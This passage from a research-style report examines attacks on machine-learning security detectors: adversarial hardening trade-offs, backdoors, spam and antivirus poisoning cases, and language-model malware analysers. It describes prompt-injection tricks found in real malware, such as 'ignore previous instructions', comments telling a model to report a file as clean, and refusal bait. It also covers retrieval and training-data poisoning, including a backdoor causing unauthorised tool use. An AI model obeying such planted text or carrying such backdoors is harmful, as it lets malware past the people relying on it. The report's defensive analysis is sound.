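Hoffman argues that the owner of a malware detector faces both disguised and ordinary malware, and that hardening the detector against disguised malware may make it miss more of the ordinary kind. Constant retraining makes this trade-off harder, because the detector has to learn from new malware without learning what attackers want to teach it. Hoffman quotes the machine-learning researchers Goodfellow and Papernot, who likened the available defences to a game of whack-a-mole.

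*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) has since supported much of this with a test on malware from 2024. The test used a Windows malware detector that converts files into images and was updated every month with 500 newly labelled files. One attacker knew everything about the detector and made slight changes to the whole image. The other saw only the detector's score and rearranged the program's code without breaking the malware. The table shows how often each attack got previously detected malware past the detectors.

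| Detector | Changes to the image | Changes to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 100% | 13% |
| Hardened against image changes | 2–5% (best versions, small changes) | Mostly about as high as without hardening, or higher |
| Hardened against program changes | 100% | 3–5% |

Hardening worked well against the attack the developers had prepared for but did not protect against the other. It also did not reliably protect against a stronger version of the attack they had prepared for. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much as the training had allowed for, the attack's success rate against one of the better hardened detectors rose to 70%.

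The drawbacks of this training varied widely. Training on altered versions of only the newest malware reduced detection of ordinary malware by at most 4%. Altering the older malware too lowered the success rate of program changes from 5% to 3%, but it cut detection of ordinary malware by 32–44% and took 77 times as long as training without any defence. The tradeoff is therefore real, but a developer can sacrifice far too much detection and training time for a small gain in robustness. The image attack is less of a threat than its 100% success rate suggests, because Li and colleagues changed the image and did not produce a working program to match it.

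Hardening a detector may make it worse than it was before, but none of this makes it worse than no detector. In the opening example, disguising the malware adds 15 to its cost and poisoning the detector adds 3. Hardening that doubled the cost of the disguise would achieve nothing, because the criminal would poison the detector anyway. If it also cut the cost of poisoning from 3 to 2, malware would cost 12 instead of 13.

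### Does hardening help backdoors?

Hardening a model may make backdoor attacks easier. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small patch to 5% of the training images in three well-known collections, using only correctly labelled images from one class. They then trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, and counted how often the patch made each network assign other images to that class.

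| Image collection | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features each network learns. A normally trained network uses many faint patterns that a slight alteration can destroy. Adversarial training makes a network ignore these patterns and rely on stronger, more visible features. The trigger is a strong, visible feature that always comes with the same label, so an adversarially trained network learns it readily.

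Hardening also made one cleanup method more effective. This method reconstructs the likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. With a complicated trigger on ImageNet, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 96% to 40% in the normal network and from 50% to 4% in the hardened one. The two networks had faced different versions of the attack, so hardening may not account for the whole difference.

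According to a review summary published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference where the paper appeared, the reviewers questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. They thought the results showed only that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up this type of trigger more easily.

Later tests support the narrower reading. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a backdoor that always worked after normal training and worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the result depends on which alterations the developer trains against and how large they are. On CIFAR-10, training against small and moderate changes in pixel values increased the backdoor's success, as Weng and colleagues had found. Training against larger changes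 cut the backdoor's success to almost zero, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images to about 70%.

Training against images with slightly shifted pixels worked better. It reduced the success rate of a small patch from 100% to 3%, probably because shifting the pixels distorts the patch. Accuracy was 84%. This training did not work well against a faint picture spread over the whole image, but training against changes in pixel values worked well there. Gao and colleagues combined the two methods and reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 97% to 2%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 82%.

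Hardening can therefore help or hinder a backdoor, and an owner can't tell which without testing the hardened model against the triggers an attacker might use. All of these experiments used image classifiers. A trigger in a program is a set of unusual feature values and doesn't resemble a pixel shift, so the figures are weak evidence of how a hardened malware detector would respond.

### Moving the attack to someone else

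A detector can leave others worse off without making anyone easier to attack than before. Suppose that two companies each take 10 units of effort to attack, and one installs a detector that raises its figure to 14. The other still takes 10, but it is now the easier target of the two and may face more attacks.

The best evidence on this comes from car theft. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, reasoned that a visible lock may send the thief to another car, while a hidden tracker makes every car riskier to steal. They found that thefts fell sharply in cities where Lojack was available. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* puts the fall at 50% in Boston, 35% in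 Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles.

In Mexico, Lojack prevented far more car thefts than it displaced, even though thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Ford fitted it to certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%. There were about 119 fewer thefts of protected cars a year, but 22 more thefts of the same models in states without Lojack, so about 18% of the reduction was displaced. He found no clear increase in thefts of other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for particular cars.

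None of the studies discussed here provides comparable measurements for computer security. Hoffman writes in his January 2021 report that attackers will avoid learning-based defences if they can, for example by tricking someone into revealing a password. Such attackers would still be targeting the same victim by a different route, and he gives no figures for this.

The amount of displacement probably depends on the attacker. A spammer who writes to everyone has no other targets to switch to, and a spy who wants one ministry's files won't settle for another's. A ransomware gang that can work on only a few companies at a time has the most reason to choose the least protected. Hidden detectors are also unlikely to deter attackers the way Lojack deterred car thieves, because a detector usually just blocks a file, while a tracker can lead the police to the thief. But unlike a car lock, a detector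 that reports new malware to its vendor may also protect the vendor's other customers.

### Would states break in earlier?

In a January 2021 report, Hoffman considers what happens when the attackers and defenders are governments. He calls his forecast "necessarily speculative" and presents it as a possible worst case. He assumes that learning-based defences will become good enough for states to depend on, and that the weaknesses researchers have found in them will persist.

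A detector that outsiders can't examine is hard to attack, so a government might break in while its rival is still developing it, to steal the model or the training data or to plant a backdoor. Hoffman suggests that a detector may be easier to attack during development than once it is finished, especially when developers start from an existing model or use open-source code.

Defenders would have a reason to break in as well. They can't simply patch a learning-based detector, and preparing it for every possible attack may be impossible. If they knew which attack a rival had ready, they could prepare for that one. But a rival who discovered the intrusion couldn't tell whether it was meant to help with defence or to prepare an attack. Hoffman worries that this could speed up a crisis.

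A detector that forces a rival to infiltrate its development passes the cheapest-route test, because infiltration is expensive. The danger is greater for bystanders. If a state plants a backdoor in a model that many developers build on, criminals may find it too, and could get past every detector based on that model with very little effort. The owners of those detectors would be no safer than if they had no detector, and less safe if they had dropped other safeguards.

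The technical premises have held up fairly well since 2021. Li and colleagues' results fit the claim that hardening against one attack leaves others open, and Souly and colleagues' work on language models shows that a small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even in a large model. Neither finding shows whether governments would break in earlier as a result. Hoffman himself cites a report of a cheaper method, in which a unit of the Chinese military bought foreign antivirus products, probably to look for ways to defeat them. A state that can buy the detector has less need to steal it. He also allows that learning-based security might mature as cryptography did, or stall, in which case attackers would carry on much as before.

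### Why a flawed detector can still be worth having

Hoffman reports that many security companies are not especially worried about attacks on their models because they use the models in limited roles alongside other tools. A file that fools the detector may still be caught when it runs in a sandbox, or may no longer work after the attacker has altered it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so each additional safeguard makes the attack harder.

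Eykholt and colleagues make the same argument against much of the research on evasion, which assumes that the attacker can send unlimited queries to an unmonitored model. They ran a standard black-box attack 100 times against a hardened image classifier. Without monitoring, it succeeded every time, after an average of 72 queries. When they added a monitor that raised an alarm if recent queries looked too similar, the attack succeeded only 13 times. An attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the attack queries could still succeed almost every time, but this took extra queries and required guessing how far back the monitor's records went. The test had only one user, so it did not cover an attacker with many accounts.

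Using several detectors can also make attacks harder. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that malware altered to fool one detector was generally less effective against others, and that a group of detectors could reduce the damage.

The argument for layers depends on the owner keeping the other safeguards, which Hoffman expects to become harder as organisations rely more on learning-based tools. It also depends on the layers failing separately. If getting past one scanner takes 3 units of effort and getting past another takes 4, an attacker normally needs 7 to get past both. But if both scanners learn from the same labels, the attacker may be able to get past both with 3 units by poisoning those labels once.

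## What changes when the detector is a language model?

Older detectors turn a file into numbers and compute a score. A language model takes the file's text and a written request to explain what the file does and whether it is harmful, then produces a written answer. Security companies already use such models on suspicious items. VirusTotal (2026), for example, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to summarise add-on packages for OpenClaw, an AI agent.

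The model receives the owner's request and the attacker's file as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *ALIBI* (2026), a paper on one such attack, points out that malware analysis is exposed to it by design, because the model has to read what the attacker wrote.

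Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in the title of a 2025 article that prompt injection may be worse. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted program analysis, cites that article.

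Attackers can also tamper with documents that the model looks up or with its training data. Both require more access than putting instructions in a file that the attacker writes anyway.

### Instructions in the file

*GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs a program that delivers further malware. It also contains a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon, though comments have no effect when a script runs. ESET concludes that the group wanted a language model to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

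ESET inferred that purpose from the comment, without naming a product that the comment defeated or establishing that the target used a language model. The inference is plausible because in other recent attacks the group checked whether well-known analysis programs were running. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group typically targets transport and energy, and that it has handed victims over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

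Other attackers have tried different wording. ESET lists malicious Python packages that contained fake system instructions, and a related package that contained an instruction for any model reading it to report the package as clean. The author of another package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

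Filler can help malicious code evade detection even without instructions to the model. In Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), researchers put a long stretch of blank lines before openly malicious code in an OpenClaw package. OpenClaw's scanner truncated the file before it reached the code. VirusTotal's model received the file but seemed to misinterpret it, and the package passed both checks.

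*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, is the broadest survey of such tricks in real malware. It covers four malware families and 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The techniques range from using a plain comment to claim that the file is harmless to inserting text tailored to particular models, which Talos calls template spraying. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and a two-line comment at the top describes it as a harmless arithmetic program. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors.

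Talos found these samples by searching for text addressed to AI systems, using a toolkit that Fetterman described in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026). The 84 samples show that attackers use the trick, but because Talos searched for it, they can't be used to estimate what share of malware contains it.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the model's verdict in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Talos's newsletter, *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), gives the same figure for the techniques in general, which makes them sound more effective than the survey does. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so an attacker would benefit even if the success rate were much lower. The detector's owner could ask the model three times and flag the file if any answer is "malicious". If the three runs were independent, this would reduce the attacker's chance from 35% to about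 4% (0.35³), but they probably aren't, because text that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again.

A simple rule can find text that gives the model a command, but it would miss the text in *ALIBI*, which contains none. That text presents a suspicious program as a legitimate security tool and gives innocent explanations for the system functions that malware often calls. The model still follows its owner's instructions and reasons in an orderly way, but it reaches the wrong conclusion. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect these attacks because the text has to be readable, but real software contains plenty of similar documentation, so readable text can still be hard to identify as an attack.

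Crude commands have also become less effective. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample that told AI systems to ignore their previous instructions, which failed against the models tested. Believable cover stories may therefore remain a problem for longer.

### Why a refusal is not a clean verdict

GuardBreaker can get malware through only if the software around the model takes a missing answer to mean the file is safe. Suppose a program searches the model's reply for the word "malicious" and passes the file if it doesn't find it. A refusal, an empty reply, or an answer based on half the file would then let the file through. The result is a false negative, even though the attacker hasn't convinced the model of anything.

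A refusal may be evidence that a file is malicious. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company scans a million files, of which 10,000 are malicious. A tenth of the malicious files contain bait like GuardBreaker's, and the bait makes the model refuse 30% of the time, which gives 300 refusals. The model also refuses one in 10,000 of the harmless files, or 99 files. About 75% of the refused files are then malicious, compared with 1% of all files. A company that handles weapons research or security training material would see more refusals of harmless files. But as long as the model refuses malicious files more often than harmless ones, passing every refused file means passing a group that is more likely than average to be malicious.

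Blocking every file the model refuses to analyze creates a different weakness. An attacker could insert text that triggers a refusal into someone else's harmless file so that the scanner blocks it, much as a planted pattern made Microsoft Defender delete databases.

The safest course is to record a refusal as "no verdict" and send the file to a check that doesn't use a language model. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that ordinary pattern-matching rules and rules based on a program's behaviour still work on such files. Analysts need to review files that remain unclear, although an attacker can exploit this too by submitting many such files.

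In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco (2026) warns that a model's refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that an attacker already inside the network may finish the job while the investigation waits for a human. A model may also refuse by accident, without any bait from the attacker. More computation doesn't reliably solve the problem. Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. Bianco wants security teams to set the limits on their own models, which would reduce refusals but wouldn't stop attackers from deceiving the model with a cover story.

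### Poisoned documents that the model looks up

Many systems let a language model search a collection of documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Owners can update the collection without retraining the model, and so can an attacker who manages to add text to it.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an intrusion detector. The detector used a collection of 2,000 labelled records of network connections, 200 for each of nine kinds of attack and 200 for harmless traffic. It turned each new connection into a short description, looked up the five most similar records and gave them to Mistral-7B, a small open language model, which named the type of traffic. An attacker might reach such a collection through outside threat feeds or a knowledge base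 that several organisations share.

The poisoned records were descriptions of real attacks relabelled as harmless. They kept their original position in the search index, so a new attack of the same kind tended to bring them up. The defence compared each record with the average position of every traffic type. If *d*(label) is the record's distance from the average for its stated label, and *d*(nearest) is its distance from the closest average, the penalty is roughly

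(*d*(label) − *d*(nearest)) / *d*(label).

A relabelled attack that lies 10 units from the harmless average and 4 from an attack average gets a penalty of 0.6. The system moves the record down the list but does not delete it. Two further checks penalise records that match the search poorly or appear to contain instructions.

The table gives the detector's average F1 score over the ten types of traffic.

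| Poison added, relative to the collection's size | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues report that at 30% poisoning, the detector keeps 57% of its clean score with the defence and about 62% without it. The defence did not help at poisoning rates of 5% or more, and it made results slightly worse at the higher rates. They attribute this to useful records losing their place when the system reorders the list. Adding one or two poisoned records had no effect.

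They also added instructions to one retrieved record. When the model received only that record, the instructions changed its answer in 35% to 55% of cases, depending on the wording. When it also received four clean records, the instructions changed its answer in only 0.6% to 2.4% of cases. Retrieving several records therefore gave much better protection than the defence did. The defence reorders records, so it had no effect when there was only one, and with five it lowered the detector's score for three of the five wordings.

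The detector was so weak that we can learn little from these figures about a good one. XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same connections. In a separate test, the most similar record was of the right type only 17.5% of the time, and the five retrieved records included one of the right type only 19% of the time. Five records picked at random would have included one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The search seems to have returned several records of the same wrong type, so the clean records had little useful information for the poison to spoil.

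### Poisoned training data

The best evidence on poisoning a language model's training data comes from Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch and found that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few long novels, and one person could easily put that much text online.

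A backdoor in a language model is easier to trigger when the model is used as a detector than when it is used as a chatbot. The attacker writes the file that the detector inspects and can include the trigger in it, whereas with a chatbot they have to get the trigger into the conversation. A backdoor in a widely used model might also affect every security product built on it.

However, the backdoor in the main experiment made the models write gibberish. A detector that writes gibberish gives no verdict, which is dangerous only if its owner then treats the input as clean. Even the largest model was far smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues also tested further training, which is closer to a detector's situation. They taught a finished model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Companies adapt general models to security work through this kind of further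 training, often with far less data than the original training needed.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) planted a backdoor that made a model misclassify security alerts. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes similar models, which classify a harmful prompt as safe when a trigger appears.

Owners quickly update the filters that screen requests to chatbots with newly discovered jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. The most worrying result for detectors is that the attacker in Huang and colleagues' study could make such a filter pass harmful requests as well as block harmless ones. When poisoned examples, all labelled harmful, made up 1% of the training data, the filter passed 87% of general harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

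The attack uses added examples that lack something common in safe texts. Suppose many safe texts mention a particular novel. The attacker takes a few of them, removes the mention and gets them into the training data labelled as harmful. The data now has similar texts under both labels, but the ones that mention the novel are all labelled safe. The filter learns to treat the mention as a sign of safety, so the attacker adds it to a harmful request to get the request past the filter. Restricting an attacker to harmful examples hinders a spammer who wants spam accepted, but it gave this filter little protection.

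Owners can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, more training on clean text slowly weakened one. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that harmless reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can strengthen one. The backdoor in that study made the model use a tool without authorisation. Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none of the 13 contained that behaviour. A language model instructed to look for problems flagged 22 responses and was right about one. Someone looking specifically for odd tool use would probably have noticed the behaviour.

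### Old weaknesses and new ones

Several of these attacks resemble attacks on older detectors. *ALIBI*'s cover story works much like the strings in the Cylance bypass. Relabelled records in a search collection resemble spoofed labels in a training set, but they take effect as soon as the model looks them up, and the owner can remove them without retraining. Attackers can also practise in private, much as others tune text against AI-text detectors, because anyone can buy access to many of the models that security products use. They still have to guess the owner's written instructions and how the surrounding software uses the model's answer.

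Older detectors don't follow instructions in the text they examine. An attacker can cause SpamBayes to learn the wrong score for a word, but can't stop it from scoring by writing an instruction in an email. Older detectors also don't refuse to process offensive material, as a language model might. GuardBreaker tries to exploit a safety rule that the model's developer added, and the rule may be working as intended when it causes the detector to fail.

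Language models can examine things that older detectors handle badly. A package for an AI agent may contain no malicious code, only plain-language instructions to download a program or hand over private data, so a scanner that looks for known code has nothing to match. VirusTotal's model can summarise what the package would do, regardless of its description, and give an analyst reasons to check.

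Language models have no such advantage with network traffic, where the evidence is mostly numbers. Apurba and colleagues' system was less accurate than XGBoost and took about 1.9 seconds per connection, so a million connections would take its processor about 22 days. Apurba and colleagues suggest running a fast conventional detector first and using the language model to explain its alarms. An attack that the first detector misses would then never reach the language model.

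## How often does this happen outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how often attackers poison detectors in real use. Only a handful of cases are public, most described by the companies under attack. Attackers clearly try, and in at least two cases doctored files led security products to flag harmless software on customers' computers. Nobody has shown that poisoned data let spam or malware through in any of the public cases.

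### The 2006 argument among filter makers

By 2006 spammers were padding their messages with random words, and filter makers disagreed about whether this harmed filters that count words, such as SpamBayes. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that the makers' opinions matched the kind of filter they made. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said padding worked. Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters counted words, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as the author of a word-counting filter called POPFile.

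The two sides were partly talking about different effects of putting innocent words in spam. The words may help a message get past the filter immediately, which is evasion, or they may poison the filter later, if the user reports the message and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

Most of the published tests concerned evasion. Adding random words got just 0.04% of messages past POPFile. Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, but critics objected that their test messages had almost no header information, which most filters rely on. Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested poisoning by adding common words to the spam that a filter trained on. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

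Graham-Cumming then tried his own poisoning attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word. The filter trained on its own verdicts, so every message raised the total amount of spam without raising the count of any ordinary spam word. With 100 such messages for each real spam message, a word that had occurred in 4% of the spam fell to about 0.04%, which made it weaker evidence of spam. After 341,700 extra messages, the filter's catch rate had fallen from 99.80% to just under 97%, and 101 spam messages were delivered.

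Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Two years later, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes showed that it could be practical. But that attack was also an experiment, and Graham-Cumming's review contains no example of a filter that spammers had poisoned in real use.

### Spam reported as "not spam"

The clearest public account of attempts to poison a working spam filter comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". His team counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

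Google saw surges of false reports and inferred that spammers were trying to move the boundary between spam and good mail in their favour. The inference is reasonable, since honest users have little reason to mark spam as good mail in bulk, and Bursztein describes a busy black market in the accounts a spammer would need. He does not say how many reports arrived, how much weight Gmail gave them, or whether any spam got through as a result, and nobody outside Google can check the figures.

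Bursztein also describes people using feedback to harm others. A post on a criminal forum discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and in 2017 a group of 4chan users gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. The CNN incident shows how readily people organise to send false feedback, although app ratings don't train a malware detector. He adds that some attackers give fake likes to other people's content in the hope that the company will punish the content's owner, so the apparent beneficiary may be innocent.

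### Ransomware copies on VirusTotal

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes a case study on VirusTotal. According to *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a summary in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text strings, shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compilation time. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one original into many variants.

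An early version of MITRE's entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee. According to this version, several security companies began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. It also states that the variants poisoned the data that learning-based detectors use to recognise the family.

That last step is weak because neither entry names a detector whose decisions changed. The labels may not even have been wrong, since a broken copy of ransomware is harmless but still made of ransomware code. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt training data, or only to see which variants the scanners recognised, which is what customers of criminal scanning services pay for. The case shows that one person can quickly fill a shared source with odd files and that scanners will label them. Label-spoofing experiments on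 VirusTotal later showed the same thing under controlled conditions.

### The false alarms of 2012 and 2013

The best-documented damage comes from doctored harmless files, which attackers use to carry out the 2006 allergy attack against commercial products. An attacker takes a legitimate program, inserts fragments that scanners associate with malware, and submits the result to VirusTotal. Security companies' automated systems then generate a signature for the altered copy. If that signature matches a part the copy shares with the original, the scanner flags the original too.

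Microsoft published the fullest account. On 7 March 2013 its antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility. Jia and Batchelder (2013) reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft fixed it within eight hours. The company's investigation found that hundreds of crafted files had reached its systems the day before.

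Other companies described similar trouble, some of them to Reuters two years later.

| Company | Period | What it received | Damage it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab | 2012 and 2013 | Several dozen altered copies of the Steam, Mail.ru and QQ programs | Flagged genuine updates of all three in November 2012 |
| Microsoft | From March 2013 | About 300 altered harmless files, then about 2,000 junk files | Three false detections |
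| AVG | About 2009 to early 2013 | Waves of doctored files, usually four a year | None specified |
| Avast | Not stated | Altered network drivers in several language versions | None specified |

The companies broadly agree about what they received but know much less about why. In their slides for *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) listed the attackers' goals as "assumed". They thought the attackers were looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's automation in the first wave and in its signatures in the second, perhaps to prepare for an attack on a chosen victim. They searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used the product for such an attack, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

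Two of the crafted files also ended up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A scanner that correctly ignored them would have lost marks, which gave companies a reason to flag them. An unrelated dispute in 2017 also involved harmless files in a product test. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* summarises an Ars Technica report that nine of the 48 files Cylance supplied as malware for a test were harmless. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and the engineer running the test suspected a sales tactic. The dispute was about test data and is not evidence that anyone poisoned a detector.

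### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015 Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab accused the Russian antivirus company of being behind some of the doctored files. They said it had secretly tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files, in a campaign that ran on and off for more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast among others. They also said the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks partly to punish smaller rivals for copying his company's detections.

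Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this outright. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the story a mixture of facts and "pure fiction" and pointed out that his own products had also been attacked. He also wrote that when antivirus companies met privately in 2013 to discuss the attacks, some participants thought another antivirus company might be responsible. When Reuters later asked about emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab replied that they might not be genuine.

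The accusation remains unproven. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. The denial doesn't disprove the accusation either, because a company that was attacked in 2012 could still have attacked others.

Both sides agree that antivirus companies copied one another. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab announced that it had uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal as an experiment. According to Reuters, the company told VirusTotal that ten files were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies flagged them too. (Kaspersky Lab says it uploaded 20 files.) Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven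 products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did, though Dr.Web itself had never flagged them. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone.

For detectors, these tests matter more than who was guilty, because they show how one company's mistake can spread to enough scanners to produce a false label. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept each other's verdicts, so the copying may have declined since.

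### Do real attackers bother?

Many people who run learning-based systems think researchers worry about the wrong attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academics and industry researchers, argues for this view. Many published attacks depend on calculating a gradient, which shows what small changes to an item would most alter a detector's score.

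Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 of them. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been designed to fool it. Attackers had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). Some pages contained misspellings such as "Passwrd". The researchers found no sign that the attackers had calculated gradients, though they admit that only the attackers could say for certain.

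The effort required explains much of this. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that calculating a disguise takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks. He asked why he should prioritise such attacks when many more common ones already got past detectors. Large systems also give attackers little information for calculating a disguise. On Facebook, a spammer must pass checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before a model assesses the content, and usually can't tell which check stopped the post.

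Most research has not examined security detectors or real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran tests on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Just 20% experimented on real systems. Even the Cylance bypass came from people whom the CERT Coordination Center describes as security researchers.

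Surveys summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that practitioners gave these attacks low priority. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning, and most did not know how to respond, though poisoning was their main worry. A developer in a 2021 study said, "I never thought about securing my ML models." When Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defences in 2022, the general reaction was "Why do so?" In 2020, the consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool a model. In August 2022, Apruzzese's team searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

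This evidence is more informative about evasion than about poisoning. The phishing study examined only disguised pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently passed. The surveys measured concern, and a developer who has never thought about securing a model is unlikely to have checked it for poisoned data. An attacker can also poison a detector without using gradients. Anyone with an email account can report spam as "not spam", and the doctored files of 2013 relied on knowledge of how scanners worked. The finding that attackers prefer simple methods is a good reason to doubt that they use the optimised backdoors in research papers, but they may still poison data in simpler ways.

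### Why successful poisoning could stay hidden

The documented cases are the kind that people notice. When a scanner quarantines printer software on thousands of computers, customers complain. A successful backdoor draws no such complaints, because any malware it lets through looks to the victim like an ordinary missed detection, and detectors miss malware every day for other reasons.

MITRE's catalogue includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users repeatedly fed it racist language, and it began to produce such language unprompted. The poisoning was obvious because anyone could read what Tay wrote. Poisoning a malware detector would be harder to notice, because few people see what the detector lets through and nobody sees all of it.

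Even when a company does notice, outsiders may not hear about it. The company holds the training data and the logs, and an admission could damage its reputation and help the next attacker. The antivirus companies discussed the doctored files in private. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to try to identify the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness. Some deliberate false alarms are probably mistaken for accidents, since false alarms also have many innocent causes and companies often correct them after only a few customers are affected.

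None of this shows that hidden poisoning is common, but a lack of reports is only limited evidence against it, especially for recent years. The text addressed to AI analysts in malware from 2025 and 2026 is evasion, and the sources discussed here include no confirmed poisoning of a detector in use in either year. But AVG received waves of doctored files for about four years, and its former chief technology officer described them to Reuters two years after the last one. A campaign that began in 2025 could easily still be unknown to the public.

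## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A detector's owner may never find out that someone has poisoned it, so defences have to be in place beforehand. They can act on the data before training, the training itself, the design of the model, or the system around it. Researchers have found ways past most of the defences they have tested, and they have published hardly any tests of some of the simplest precautions.

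### Testing each message before training on it

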